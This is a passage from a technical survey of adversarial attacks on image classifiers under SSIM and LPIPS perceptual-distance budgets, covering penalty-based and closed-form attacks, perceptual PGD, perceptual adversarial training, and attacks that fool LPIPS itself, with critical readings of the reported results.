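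More recent attacks often keep steps in pixel units and handle SSIM separately. *MS-GAGA* (2025) adds 0.3 · (1 − SSIM) to the loss of a PGD attack and searches for the smallest ε that succeeds. If the attack starts from the original image, such a penalty has no effect on the first step because its gradient is zero there. The gradient then grows roughly in proportion to the change in the image. The penalty discourages changes that strongly reduce SSIM, but it doesn't set the distance each step covers.

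*ARMOR++* (2026), an attack on deepfake detectors, requires its images to satisfy both an L-infinity limit and a minimum SSIM. It enforces the L-infinity limit by clipping but turns the SSIM minimum into a penalty, citing SSIM's nonlinearity. Nonlinearity alone doesn't rule out direct enforcement, since the L2 norm is also nonlinear and projecting onto an L2 ball takes a single multiplication. Bisection can enforce the SSIM minimum with about ten extra SSIM evaluations.

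No published rule from 2025 or 2026 seems to set every step of an attack in units of SSIM, or to justify a step size by arguing that SSIM is approximately a metric. Such an argument would support adding up steps measured in d, but not dividing a gradient by its distance.

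## How do attacks that limit SSIM work, and what did they find?

Attacks that limit SSIM have fooled nearly every image classifier in the published tests, including classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The two most fully described designs date from 2021. Hameed and György penalise an image for breaking a limit on SSIM, while Pochimireddy and colleagues solve for the best step within such a limit. Both attacks beat PGD by wide margins, but they had looser budgets or stopped earlier than PGD, so SSIM may account for little of the difference.

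### Penalties for breaking a limit

Hameed and György measure an attack's progress with a loss taken from Carlini and Wagner, who published an influential L-p attack in 2017:

ℓ = c · max(0, score of the correct class − highest score of any other class).

The attacker lowers ℓ, which reaches zero when another class scores higher than the correct one. The constant c sets the weight of fooling the classifier relative to preserving the image.

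They replace the limit on SSIM with four conditions on the altered image y:

1. S1 is at least ζ1.
2. S2 is at least ζ2.
3. 2μ_x μ_y ≥ −C1.
4. 2(x − μ_x)·(y − μ_y) ≥ −C2.

The last two keep the search where 1 − S1 and 1 − S2 are quasi-convex. The third always holds, because pixel values are never negative.

Let g_i be the amount by which the image breaks condition i, so that g_i is negative while the condition holds. The attack then works on the sum ℓ + λ1g1 + λ2g2 + λ3g3 + λ4g4, where each multiplier λ_i sets the penalty for breaking one condition. Every iteration updates the perturbation and the multipliers together:

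1. Move the perturbation δ down the gradient of the sum.
2. Clip the pixels to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Raise λ_i if the image breaks condition i and lower it otherwise, but never below zero.

If the image changes too much, the penalties outweigh the loss and reverse some of the change. Once the classifier gives a wrong answer, ℓ is zero and only the penalties still act. An outer search starts c at 0.001, multiplies it by ten until the attack succeeds, and then bisects. The search runs nine rounds of 1,000 iterations, or 9,000 gradients per image, and keeps the best image it finds.

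The multipliers make violations of the limits less likely but do not prevent them. On CIFAR-10, Hameed and György set both limits, ζ1 and ζ2, to 0.99. By the same formula, an image that met both would have an SSIM of at least 0.98, but a few of their successful adversarial images scored below 0.7.

One version of the attack starts from the original image, and the other starts from the result of the elastic net attack.

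### The best step inside a sphere

Pochimireddy and colleagues also split SSIM into S1 and S2, but they treat the loss as linear near the current image, as PGD does. On one MNIST digit, they found that the limit on S2 affected the solution about 145 times as strongly as the limit on S1. They therefore fix the mean brightness and keep only the limit on S2, which they write as S2 ≥ 1 − ε₂². The problem becomes

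maximise gᵀy subject to μ_y = μ_x and S2(x, y) ≥ 1 − ε₂²,

where g is the gradient of the loss. The solution lies one radius along the gradient from the centre of the ball of allowed images. Their closed-form approximation is

y = μ_x + k(x − μ_x) + r · g/‖g‖, with k = 1/(1 − ε₂²).

The first two terms give the centre, which has slightly more contrast than the original, and r is the radius. The formula is approximate because a gradient with a nonzero mean also changes the image's brightness.

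Subtracting the mean from g before dividing by its length gives the exact solution. Pochimireddy and colleagues instead used a general-purpose solver for the exact problem and found it too slow for ImageNet. They didn't need a solver, because their statement of the problem sets no limits on individual pixels.

Their published formula for the radius contains an error. In this notation, the correct radius is given by

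r² = (k² − 1)‖x − μ_x‖² + kε₂²C,

where C is C2 times the number of pixels. The paper has k² in place of k² − 1. With ε₂ = 0.005, the correct radius is about 0.7% of the image's length after subtracting the mean, and the printed radius is about 100%. A step of the printed size, uncorrelated with the image, would lower S2 to 0.67. The paper reports average SSIM values near 0.998, so the experiments probably used the correct radius.

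If the classifier still gives the right answer, the attack computes a new gradient and repeats the step from the new image. ε₂ therefore limits how far each image is from the previous one, not from the original. Since d2 = √(1 − S2) is a metric, 50 steps of 0.005 can move the image at most 0.25 from the original, which keeps S2 at or above 0.9375. Setting a tighter overall limit requires choosing ε₂ and the number of steps together.

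The formula also treats the whole image as a single window, so it cannot scale up its steps in textured areas, whereas the steepest step under local SSIM is larger there than in flat areas. Apart from brightness and the small rise in contrast, each step follows the ordinary L2 gradient, and its length is proportional to the image's contrast.

### The missing slope at the original image

Many attacks add a penalty on D to the loss. The penalty has no effect on the first step from the original image, however large its weight, because the gradient of D is approximately 2G_xδ, which is zero when δ = 0.

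The first step can already exceed the budget, because the penalty acts only from the second step. For example, if half the pixels of a flat window go up by 2/255 and half go down by the same amount, D in that window is 0.064, which is more than a budget of 0.05.

The root distance d has no gradient at the original image. Its gradient elsewhere is approximately G_xδ / √(δᵀG_xδ), which depends on the direction of δ and doesn't shrink as δ does. The absolute value |t| behaves the same way at zero, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1.

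The two penalties also stop an attack at different distances. Suppose moving a distance η in the steepest direction raises the linearised loss by sη. With a penalty of λD, the net gain is sη − λη², which is largest at η = s/(2λ). A heavier penalty shortens this distance but never reduces it to zero. With a penalty of λd, the net gain is (s − λ)η, so the attack either stays at the original image or keeps going until the linear approximation fails. D is therefore easier to use as a penalty, although d is easier to use for setting step sizes.

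The multipliers in Hameed and György's attack stay at zero until the image breaks a limit, so the first step needs no penalty. By the time a penalty applies, the image differs from the original and D has a slope. Starting from an elastic net result also avoids the problem that D has no slope at the original, because the starting image is already different.

Pochimireddy and colleagues use no penalty. Their sphere has a positive radius from the start, so the distance is known for the first step as well as for later ones. They considered subtracting SSIM from the loss, but rejected this because it would rule out a closed-form solution and might make convergence harder.

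### Earlier uses of SSIM

Before 2021, researchers used SSIM to filter adversarial images or to choose which pixels to change. Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, introduced the perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS), which warps the altered image to line up with the original and then computes SSIM. Plain SSIM penalises small shifts and rotations heavily, and the alignment reduces that penalty. Under their definition, a misclassified image is adversarial only if its PASS reaches a threshold, which can vary with the dataset. They generated 300,000 altered ImageNet images, kept the roughly 250,000 with a PASS above 0.99, and used them as extra training data. Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual quality-preserving black-box attack against deep learning image classifiers*, attacked classifiers whose gradients the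 attacker cannot compute. Their attack ranks pixels by the gradient of SSIM, picks 20 at a time at random from the 66% with the lowest gradients, and changes them by one grey level, querying the classifier to find out whether adding or subtracting the change works better. At the original image these gradients are all zero, so the ranking becomes informative only after the first change. The attack counts as a failure if SSIM falls below 0.95. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 98.6% of images with about 1,600 queries each, while the next fastest method with a high success rate needed about 5,500.

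### Results against trained defences

Hameed and György trained an MNIST classifier on a mix of clean images and images from an L-infinity PGD attack with a budget of 0.3. The same PGD attack succeeded on only 7% of test images after this training. The elastic net attack succeeded on 100%, as did the SSIM attack that started from the elastic net result. The SSIM attack that started from the original image succeeded on close to 100%.

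For CIFAR-10, they tested three published defences: Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training; free adversarial training, which avoids the extra computation of generating adversarial images; and feature scattering, which builds its training perturbations from changes in the network's internal features. The PGD columns below give accuracy under PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, and the last column gives the success rate of both SSIM attacks, counting images regardless of their SSIM.

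| Defence | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 | Accuracy under PGD at 20/255 | Success of SSIM attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3% | 47.0% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Free adversarial training | 86.1% | 47.2% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 59.6% | 47.0% | 100% |

The elastic net attack is a better comparison than PGD because, like the SSIM attacks, it has no L-infinity limit. On MNIST, the elastic net attack and both SSIM attacks each succeeded on more than 80% of images even when the altered image had to have an SSIM of at least 0.8. When the required SSIM was higher, the SSIM attack started from the elastic net result did best, and the elastic net attack did somewhat better than the SSIM attack started from the original.

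In tests on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, limiting SSIM helped more against feature scattering. With a minimum SSIM of 0.8, the SSIM attack's success rate was 10 points higher than the elastic net attack's, and with a minimum of 0.9 the gap grew to as much as 20 points. Of the successful elastic net images, 4.5% had an SSIM below 0.7, compared with 0.65% for the SSIM attack.

Hameed and György also improved PGD with a method that takes much less computation. PGD produces an image at every step, and they kept the successful image with the highest SSIM instead of the last one. With a minimum SSIM of 0.8, this raised the success rate by about 6 to 11 percentage points across the three defences, without changing the attack's steps.

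### Results against undefended classifiers

Pochimireddy and colleagues attacked classifiers with no defence. For ImageNet they used MobileNetV2, a small network with 72% accuracy. They compared fooling rates (the share of images whose predicted label changes) at similar average image quality. They measured quality first by SSIM and then by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which depends only on the mean squared error.

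| Dataset | Average quality | L-infinity PGD | L2 PGD | Closed-form SSIM attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | SSIM 0.85 | 6.6% | 18.9% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | SSIM 0.998 | 76.1% | 84.7% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SSIM 0.998 | 92.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| MNIST | PSNR 25 dB | 29.8% | 48.7% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | PSNR 57 dB | 41.6% | 33.8% | 100% |
| ImageNet | PSNR 65 dB | 49.4% | 74.5% | 100% |

On ImageNet, the closed-form attack beat L2 PGD by 2.4 points at equal SSIM and by about 25 points at equal PSNR, a measure that ignores structure. The two gaps are not directly comparable because the quality levels are not equally strict. But the large lead under PSNR suggests that something other than SSIM contributes to the attack's success.

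The stopping rule is a likely cause. The closed-form attack stops as soon as the label changes, so it alters easy images very little. PGD normally runs for a fixed number of steps and can use its whole budget on every image. When the attacks are compared at the same average image quality, the one that stops early can therefore distort difficult images more. An L2 attack with equally small steps and the same stopping rule would be a fairer comparison.

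The changes in the last row are also too small for ordinary image files, which store pixels as whole grey levels. A PSNR of 65 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.14 grey levels, and rounding could remove much of it. Gragnaniello and colleagues tested several attacks with rounding. One that adjusts fractional pixel values succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images with neither rounding nor an SSIM limit, but on 8.7% with both.

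Pochimireddy and colleagues were mainly interested in where the changes fall. They compared the locations of the changes with class-activation maps, which are heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to the classifier's decision. They counted a pixel as changed if its local value of 1 − SSIM exceeded 0.11, and as important if its map value, which ranges from 0 to 1, exceeded 0.75.

| Attack on ImageNet images | Pixels counted as changed | Share of changed pixels in important regions |
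|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 98.2% | 16.1% |
| One-step L2 attack | 66.8% | 19.8% |
| L-infinity PGD | 32.2% | 13.3% |
| L2 PGD | 30.2% | 16.7% |
| Closed-form SSIM attack | 4.5% | 35.8% |

They conclude that perturbations limited by SSIM seem to change only the important regions, or at least concentrate on them much more than other attacks do. The results support only the weaker claim, because about 64% of the pixels changed by the closed-form attack lie outside the important regions. The fast gradient sign method changes almost every pixel, so its 16.1% is roughly the share of the image that the important regions occupy. The pixels changed by L2 PGD fall in those regions no more often than randomly chosen pixels would, while those changed by the closed-form attack do so about 2.2 times as often.

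The cause is again uncertain. The closed-form attack applies SSIM to the whole image at once, so the classifier's gradient, not the SSIM limit, directs changes to particular regions. L2 PGD uses the same gradient. Smaller perturbations and early stopping could explain much of the difference.

The clearest evidence that SSIM guidance helps comes from a test by Gragnaniello and colleagues on a face-recognition system. Their attack succeeded on 94.2% of images when it was restricted to the 66% of pixels with the lowest SSIM gradients, but on only 72% when it could choose from all pixels and nothing else changed. Both runs had to keep SSIM at or above 0.95.

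### Unequal budgets

The 7% and 100% success rates on MNIST come from attacks with different limits on pixel changes. PGD had to keep every pixel within 0.3 of its original value, which is also the limit the classifier was trained to resist. The other attacks had no such limit, and in the pair of altered 3s from the same experiment, the largest change was close to 1. Training against changes of up to 0.3 gives no reason to expect that a classifier will withstand changes three times as large. The elastic net attack did just as well without using SSIM.

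The CIFAR-10 results have the same weakness. Raising plain PGD's budget from 8/255 to 20/255 already reduces the first two defences to below 15% accuracy. Feature scattering keeps 61.6% accuracy at 20/255, but changing only PGD's loss lowers that to 47.0%, so PGD with the original loss had missed adversarial examples within its budget.

How much an SSIM limit lets pixels change depends on how the program computes SSIM. Suppose the program applies the formula once to the whole image, as Hameed and György write it, and the added pattern is uncorrelated with a colour channel whose standard deviation is 0.25. Then S2 ≥ 0.99 allows a pattern with a standard deviation of about 9/255, close to the budget used in training, while S2 ≥ 0.9 allows about 30/255. If the attack had strictly enforced its limits of 0.99, its budget would have been roughly comparable to the defences' own, but the 100% success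 rate includes images that broke those limits.

SSIM averaged over local windows gives much lower scores for similar changes. *RAID* (2025), a set of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports a mean SSIM of 0.85 at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) reports a mean of 0.892 at 8/255 for its own attack. By this measure, an image with an SSIM of 0.95 is less distorted than a typical image from a standard L-infinity attack. These averages come from particular datasets and attacks, so they can't be used to convert between SSIM and L-infinity budgets in general.

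### What people would notice

Neither of the 2021 papers reports a study with human observers. Hameed and György inspected their own CIFAR-10 images and judged that an SSIM of about 0.7 was enough to keep the class recognisable, though they found the changes perceptible even at 0.95. Their attack therefore shows that classifiers fail on images the researchers could still recognise, but it doesn't show that the changes are invisible.

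Studies of other attacks give reason to test such judgements. For *SCOOTER* (2025), Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues collected more than 34,000 ratings from 346 people on real ImageNet pictures and on images from six attacks that set no L-p limit on pixel changes. Three attacks change colours and three use image-generating diffusion models. None of the six produced images that passed as unmodified. The study did not test an attack limited by SSIM, so how people would rate one remains unknown.

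Judging an SSIM attack by its SSIM score is also partly circular. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine quality measures because they can give conflicting results for adversarial images and an attacker can optimise against a measure directly. In face-recognition tests by Gragnaniello and colleagues, for example, their attack had the best SSIM, but a rival attack scored better on two other quality measures and worse on a third.

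### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

*DASH* has the most detailed recent results for an attack that uses SSIM as its constraint. It works in stages, each of which runs ten existing attacks on the previous stage's image and outputs a weighted average of the results. The attacker learns the weights by minimising

1.3 · (classifier's confidence in the correct class) + 1.0 · (1 − SSIM).

The SSIM penalty acts on these weights instead of on individual pixels. The images it scores already differ from the original, which avoids the zero gradient at the original image.

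The researchers tested the attack on adversarially trained models from RobustBench. The table gives results for one CIFAR-10 model on 1,000 images. The second column gives the average success rate over five settings, one without further defences and four in which the defender first cleans the image, for example by JPEG compression.

| Attack | Success without cleaning | Average success over five settings | Average SSIM |
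|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, a standard group of L-p attacks | 78.4% | 71.0% | 0.869 |
| AdvAD, a recent perceptual attack | 66.8% | 62.5% | 0.831 |
| Carlini–Wagner, an L2 attack | 99.8% | 78.7% | 0.954 |
| DASH | 99.8% | 99.6% | 0.932 |

When the defender doesn't clean the images, the Carlini–Wagner attack matches DASH's success rate and has a higher SSIM, although its objective contains no SSIM term. DASH does better when the images are cleaned. *DASH* attributes this to its attack's loss, which keeps lowering the classifier's confidence in the correct class after the classifier is wrong, while the Carlini–Wagner loss stops at that point.

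On a CIFAR-100 model, going from one stage to two raised the average success rate from 51.9% to 99.5% and lowered SSIM from 0.985 to 0.946. The L-infinity attacks inside each stage have a budget of 7/255. If that budget is measured from the image that enters the stage, two stages can change a pixel by up to 14/255, so part of the gain may come from a larger total budget.

*DASH* states that an attacker cannot strictly clip an image to an SSIM limit, but bisection can do this. The resulting image may no longer fool the classifier. Without such a step, the reported SSIM is an average over images, not a limit that every image meets.

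Other recent attacks use SSIM in ways that are hard to compare. In *ARMOR++*, a component called the Conductor Agent sets the minimum SSIM, which can change between rounds of the attack. *eXIAA* (2025) blends in features from an image of the classifier's second-choice class to change the explanation of the classifier's decision while keeping SSIM high. RobustBench fixes an L-infinity budget of 8/255, but there seems to be no public leaderboard that fixes an SSIM budget or a single way of computing SSIM.

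## What changes when the distance is computed by a neural network?

A distance computed from a neural network's activations can still satisfy the triangle inequality, but it may be zero between two different images. Attacks can choose their step sizes much as they do under SSIM, but with far more computation. Training against these attacks has made classifiers more robust to kinds of attack not used in training, though somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. But small pixel changes can also cause the network to measure distance incorrectly, which weakens any perturbation budget defined by that distance.

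### From activations to a distance

The best-known learned distance is LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity), which Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, built from networks trained to classify images. Each layer of such a network has a grid of positions, and at each position a list of activations, one per channel. A channel responds to a particular pattern, such as an edge or a texture. LPIPS compares two images as follows:

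1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers.
2. At each position, divide the list of activations by its length, so that every list has length 1.
3. Subtract one image's lists from the other's, multiply each channel by a weight, and take the squared length of the result.
4. Average over the positions in each layer.
5. Add up the layers.

Writing a_lp(x) for the normalised activations of image x at position p of layer l, N_l for the number of positions and w_l for the weights, this gives

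LPIPS(x, y) = Σ_l (1/N_l) Σ_p ‖w_l ⊙ (a_lp(x) − a_lp(y))‖²,

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. For example, suppose a layer has two channels with weights of 1, and the activations at one position are (3, 4) for the original and (4, 3) for the altered image. They normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the squared length of the difference is 0.08. With all weights at 1, the squared length is always 2 minus twice the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

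The weights are learned from human judgements. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 judgements in a dataset called BAPPS, mostly by showing people a 64 × 64 patch and two distorted copies and asking which copy was closer to the original. Learning the weights is a small adjustment, with only 1,472 weights to learn for VGG, one of the three networks they used.

On the BAPPS dataset, the networks matched people's choices 67% to 69% of the time even without learned weights. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time. SSIM matched their choices 63.1% of the time and L2 distance 63.2%, so SSIM had no advantage over a pixel norm. BAPPS includes shifts and warps, which SSIM was not designed to handle.

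### The axioms with and without the square root

Laidlaw and colleagues use a different version of LPIPS in their attacks. They drop the learned weights, divide each layer's normalised activations by √N_l, and join them into one long list φ(x). Their distance is

d_φ(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂.

With all weights at 1, this is the square root of the 2018 formula. A budget of 0.5 in d_φ therefore equals 0.25 in the squared form, and learned weights change the scale again. Papers call both versions LPIPS, so the same threshold may not be equivalent across papers.

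d_φ is a Euclidean distance between lists of features, so it satisfies the triangle inequality. As with SSIM, the inequality can fail without the square root. For example, suppose the activations of three images point in directions 0°, 10° and 20° at every position of a single layer. The squared distance is 0.030 between neighboring images and 0.121 between the first and third, which is about twice the sum of the two smaller squared distances. The squared form still satisfies the relaxed inequality with K = 2. Learned weights don't change these results because they only rescale the features.

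Both versions are symmetric and never negative. *Locally Adaptive Structure and Texture Similarity for Image Quality Assessment*, a 2021 paper on a related measure, writes the weights outside the square and requires them to be at least zero, so the distance cannot be negative. A channel with a weight of zero does not affect the distance.

d_φ may violate the metric axiom that only identical images have distance zero. In the two-channel example, activations of (6, 8) normalise to the same list as (3, 4), so a change that doubles every activation adds nothing to the distance at that layer. A real network has several layers and constant terms that make exact doubling unlikely, but its structure does not guarantee that different images have different features. It is therefore safest to call d_φ a pseudometric.

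A network that computes a continuous function from an image to a shorter list of numbers must give some different images the same list. CLIP, a family of models trained to match images with captions, turns a 224 × 224 colour image with 150,528 entries into a list of several hundred numbers. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, use √(1 − cosine similarity) between such lists as a distance. They call it a pseudometric and note that 1 − cosine similarity, without the root, violates the triangle inequality. Their distance has the same form as d = √(1 − SSIM), where SSIM is also a cosine between feature lists.

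Like SSIM, d_φ has an upper limit and so can't scale as a norm does. Most of these networks set negative activations to zero, and two unit-length vectors with no negative entries have a squared distance of at most 2. With five layers, d_φ therefore cannot exceed √10, or about 3.16. Because d_φ averages over positions, features at 2.5% of the positions in every layer could become completely unlike the originals while d_φ reached only 0.5. The changed region of the image would have to be small, because each position in a deep layer responds to a large part of the image.

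### Perceptual projected gradient descent

Laidlaw and colleagues adapted PGD to this distance and called the result perceptual projected gradient descent (PPGD). The steepest step has the same form as under SSIM, with JᵀJ in place of the matrix G_x. The Jacobian J contains the derivative of each feature with respect to each pixel, so changing the pixels by δ changes the features by about Jδ. The step is (JᵀJ)⁻¹g, scaled so that ‖Jδ‖₂ equals the step size η.

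Computing J in full would be far too expensive, but the conjugate gradient method only needs the product JᵀJv for a few vectors v. PPGD gets it in two parts:

1. Add a tiny multiple h of v to the image, with h = 0.001, and see how far the features move. Jv is approximately (φ(x + hv) − φ(x))/h.
2. Hold that result fixed and use ordinary backpropagation to find the gradient of its inner product with φ(x + u), as the pixels u vary around zero. This gradient is JᵀJv.

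After five conjugate gradient iterations, the attack sets the length of the step with the short probe described earlier.

Some pixel changes hardly affect the features, and using the exact inverse would produce very large steps in those directions. If changes in some direction did not affect the features at all, the inverse would not exist. Stopping after five iterations limits this problem and saves time.

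If the step ends outside the budget, the attack has to bring the image back. The allowed set is not convex, so Laidlaw and colleagues project approximately. They tried bisection, as described for SSIM, and Newton's method. Newton's method moves the image against the gradient of the distance, by the amount that would remove the excess if the distance were linear. It usually gets inside the budget in two or three iterations.

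All this makes PPGD slow. When the classifier also supplies the features, a PPGD step with five conjugate gradient iterations and three Newton moves takes 12 forward passes and 11 backward passes through the network, compared with one of each for a PGD step.

### The Lagrangian attack

The second attack, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), replaces the constraint with a penalty. It maximises

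margin − λ · max(0, d_φ(x, x + δ) − ε),

where the margin is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. As in Hameed and György's attack, the penalty acts only outside the budget.

LPA follows the ordinary gradient of this expression and uses the features only to set the length of each step, again with a short probe. The step size starts near ε and shrinks to ε/10. Over ten steps the lengths add up to about 3.5ε, more than the 2.5ε of the usual rule. λ starts at 0.01 and grows tenfold whenever a round ends with the image outside the budget. If the image is still outside after five rounds, the attack projects it back.

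Either attack can measure distance with the classifier's own features or with those of a separate network. The table shows how often a classifier trained to resist perceptual attacks was still right on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The budget was 0.25 for the classifier's own features and 0.5 for AlexNet, an older and smaller network whose distances tend to be about twice as large.

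| Attack | Features from | Accuracy with bisection | Accuracy with Newton's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPGD | the classifier | 43.3% | 49.7% |
| PPGD | AlexNet | 45.2% | 28.7% |
| LPA | the classifier | 39.6% | 53.8% |
| LPA | AlexNet | 4.2% | 2.4% |

With AlexNet features, the choice of projection alone changes PPGD's result by 16.5 points, so a weak projection can make a classifier look much more robust than it is. LPA was far stronger than PPGD with these features, even though it doesn't use the steepest direction. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction, because the attacks also differ in their penalties, step schedules and number of rounds.

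### What people noticed

Laidlaw and colleagues tested how well LPIPS matches human perception by showing people a photograph and an altered copy for one second each, with a quarter-second gap, and asking whether the two images were the same. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs from seven attacks, each at three budgets. When the two images were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time.

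The attacks included L-infinity and L2 attacks, one on the coefficients stored in JPEG files, one that shifts pixels slightly (StAdv) and one that recolours the image (ReColorAdv). The table gives the results at the middle budget. The last column is the success rate against a classifier trained to resist that kind of attack.

| Attack | Budget | Pairs people called different | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
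| L-infinity | 4/255 | 11% | 44.3% |
| L2 | 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| JPEG | 0.125 | 16% | 25.2% |
| StAdv | 0.05 | 17% | 34.7% |
| ReColorAdv | 0.06 | 42% | 30.8% |
| PPGD | 0.5 in d_φ | 9% | 68.6% |
| LPA | 0.5 in d_φ | 27% | 98.4% |

LPIPS computed with AlexNet correlated with visibility at 0.94, better than SSIM or L2. But this correlation is between averages for whole attacks, so it is weak evidence of how well LPIPS ranks individual images. LPA's images were also three times as likely as PPGD's to be called different under the same limit of 0.5. PPGD's images may have been further inside the limit, which could explain part of the gap.

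### Perceptual adversarial training

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) has the same min–max form as ordinary adversarial training, but it limits perturbations by d_φ. LPA is too slow to run at every training step, so Laidlaw and colleagues use a faster version that runs one round, raises λ from 1 to 10 during it, and skips the final projection. They also attack only images the classifier already gets right, which saves time and keeps accuracy on unaltered images higher.

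The network that computes the distance can be a fixed AlexNet or the classifier being trained. If it is the classifier, the set of allowed perturbations changes as the classifier learns. The classifier could then, in principle, reduce its loss by making its features more sensitive, so that the same distance bound allows only smaller pixel changes.

The tests cover attacks that PAT never used in training. On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity budget was 8/255, the L2 budget was 1, and the LPA budget, measured with AlexNet, was 0.5. The column for all four attacks counts an image only if the classifier got it right under all of L-infinity, L2, StAdv and ReColorAdv.

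| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | ReColorAdv | All four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% | 53.5% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
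| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet features | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) matched or beat training on all four attacks together and took about a quarter of the time. The gain came mostly from the spatial attack, which almost completely defeats classifiers trained under an L-p norm. Against L-infinity attacks, PAT was 19 to 20 points worse than training on L-infinity directly.

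On ImageNet-100, the advantage was larger and the drawback was smaller. The joint test there also includes the JPEG attack and uses the middle budgets from the human study.

| Training on ImageNet-100 | Unaltered images | All five attacks | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| PAT, own features | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
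| PAT, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

PAT was 12 to 23 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 13 to 17 points less accurate on unaltered ImageNet-100 images. On ImageNet-100, the AlexNet version was as accurate as L2 training on unaltered images and under L2 attack, and twice as accurate under all five attacks.

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the result by comparing the sizes of the attacks under L2 and LPIPS. A spatial or recoloured image can be very far from the original in L2, so an L2 budget large enough to include it would ruin training. In LPIPS, all five kinds of attack produce images at similar distances from the original, so one moderate budget covers them. LPA also succeeded on almost every image for which an L2 or spatial attack succeeded.

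The size of the training budget accounts for some of PAT's success. When the researchers added a projection to keep the training images within the budget of 0.5, accuracy under all four CIFAR-10 attacks fell from 21.9% to 5.8%. Removing the projection but lowering the budget to 0.4 gave 4.9%. The 21.9% therefore depended on training images that exceeded the stated budget. Budget size also explains why PAT beat classifiers trained on StAdv and ReColorAdv against those same attacks on CIFAR-10. Doubling those classifiers' training budgets raised their accuracy to 76% and 81% respectively, above PAT's 65% and 71%.

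The Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA) still defeats perceptual adversarial training (PAT) almost completely. At a budget of 0.5, no model in these tests kept more than 9.8% accuracy. Training with LPIPS gave models useful robustness to several other attacks, but very little to attacks bounded by LPIPS itself.

### Small pixel changes that move LPIPS

LPIPS computes distance with the same kind of network that adversarial perturbations fool. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) tested how easily an attacker can change which of two distorted copies LPIPS ranks as closer to the original. They took 12,227 BAPPS examples in which all the human judges had chosen the same copy, and perturbed that copy to make LPIPS rank it as farther away.

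The table covers examples on which the measure agreed with people before the attack. With pixel values from 0 to 1, the fast gradient sign method could change each value by up to about 6/255, and PGD by up to about 4/255. The one-pixel attack changes a single pixel and needs only the measure's output.

| Measure | Fast gradient sign | PGD | One pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 39% flipped | 24% | 43% |
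| SSIM | 70% | 54% | 18% |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 64% | 78% | 82% |
| LPIPS with VGG | 77% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS, another learned distance | 27% | 21% | 67% |

For LPIPS with AlexNet, the successful PGD changes had a root-mean-square size of only 1.3 grey levels. The researchers judged by eye that such changes were imperceptible but did not run a study with participants.

A perturbation can flip a ranking even under L2, so a flipped ranking doesn't by itself show that a distance is unreliable. By the triangle inequality, adding δ to an image changes its L2 distance from any other image by at most ‖δ‖₂, so a small δ can reverse a ranking only when the two distances are already close. Likewise, the change in d_φ is at most the d_φ distance between the original and perturbed images, but that distance can be large even when δ is small in pixel values.

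An attacker doesn't always need to know which measure a defender uses. Ghildyal and Liu made 2,726 examples that fooled LPIPS with AlexNet through slight spatial shifts, added 20 steps of PGD, and tested them on other measures. The examples flipped 43% of the rankings by LPIPS with VGG, 33% by DISTS, 26% by SSIM and 12% by L2.

One consequence is that some images that look unchanged will lie outside the budget. In *R-LPIPS*, Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023) searched for L-infinity changes of at most 0.05 that made LPIPS as large as possible. For nearly every ImageNet-100 test image, the LPIPS distance exceeded 0.5, which they treat as the point where people start to notice a change. A classifier could score well on every image within an LPIPS budget of 0.5 and still fail on a change that few people would see.

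That example is weaker evidence that LPIPS overreacts than it seems. A change of 0.05 is about 13/255, and people in the human study noticed smaller L-infinity attacks, of 8/255, in 39% of pairs. *R-LPIPS* also uses the squared formula with learned weights, while the threshold of 0.5 comes from work that used neither squaring nor learned weights. The BAPPS experiments are better evidence, because much smaller changes flipped rankings there.

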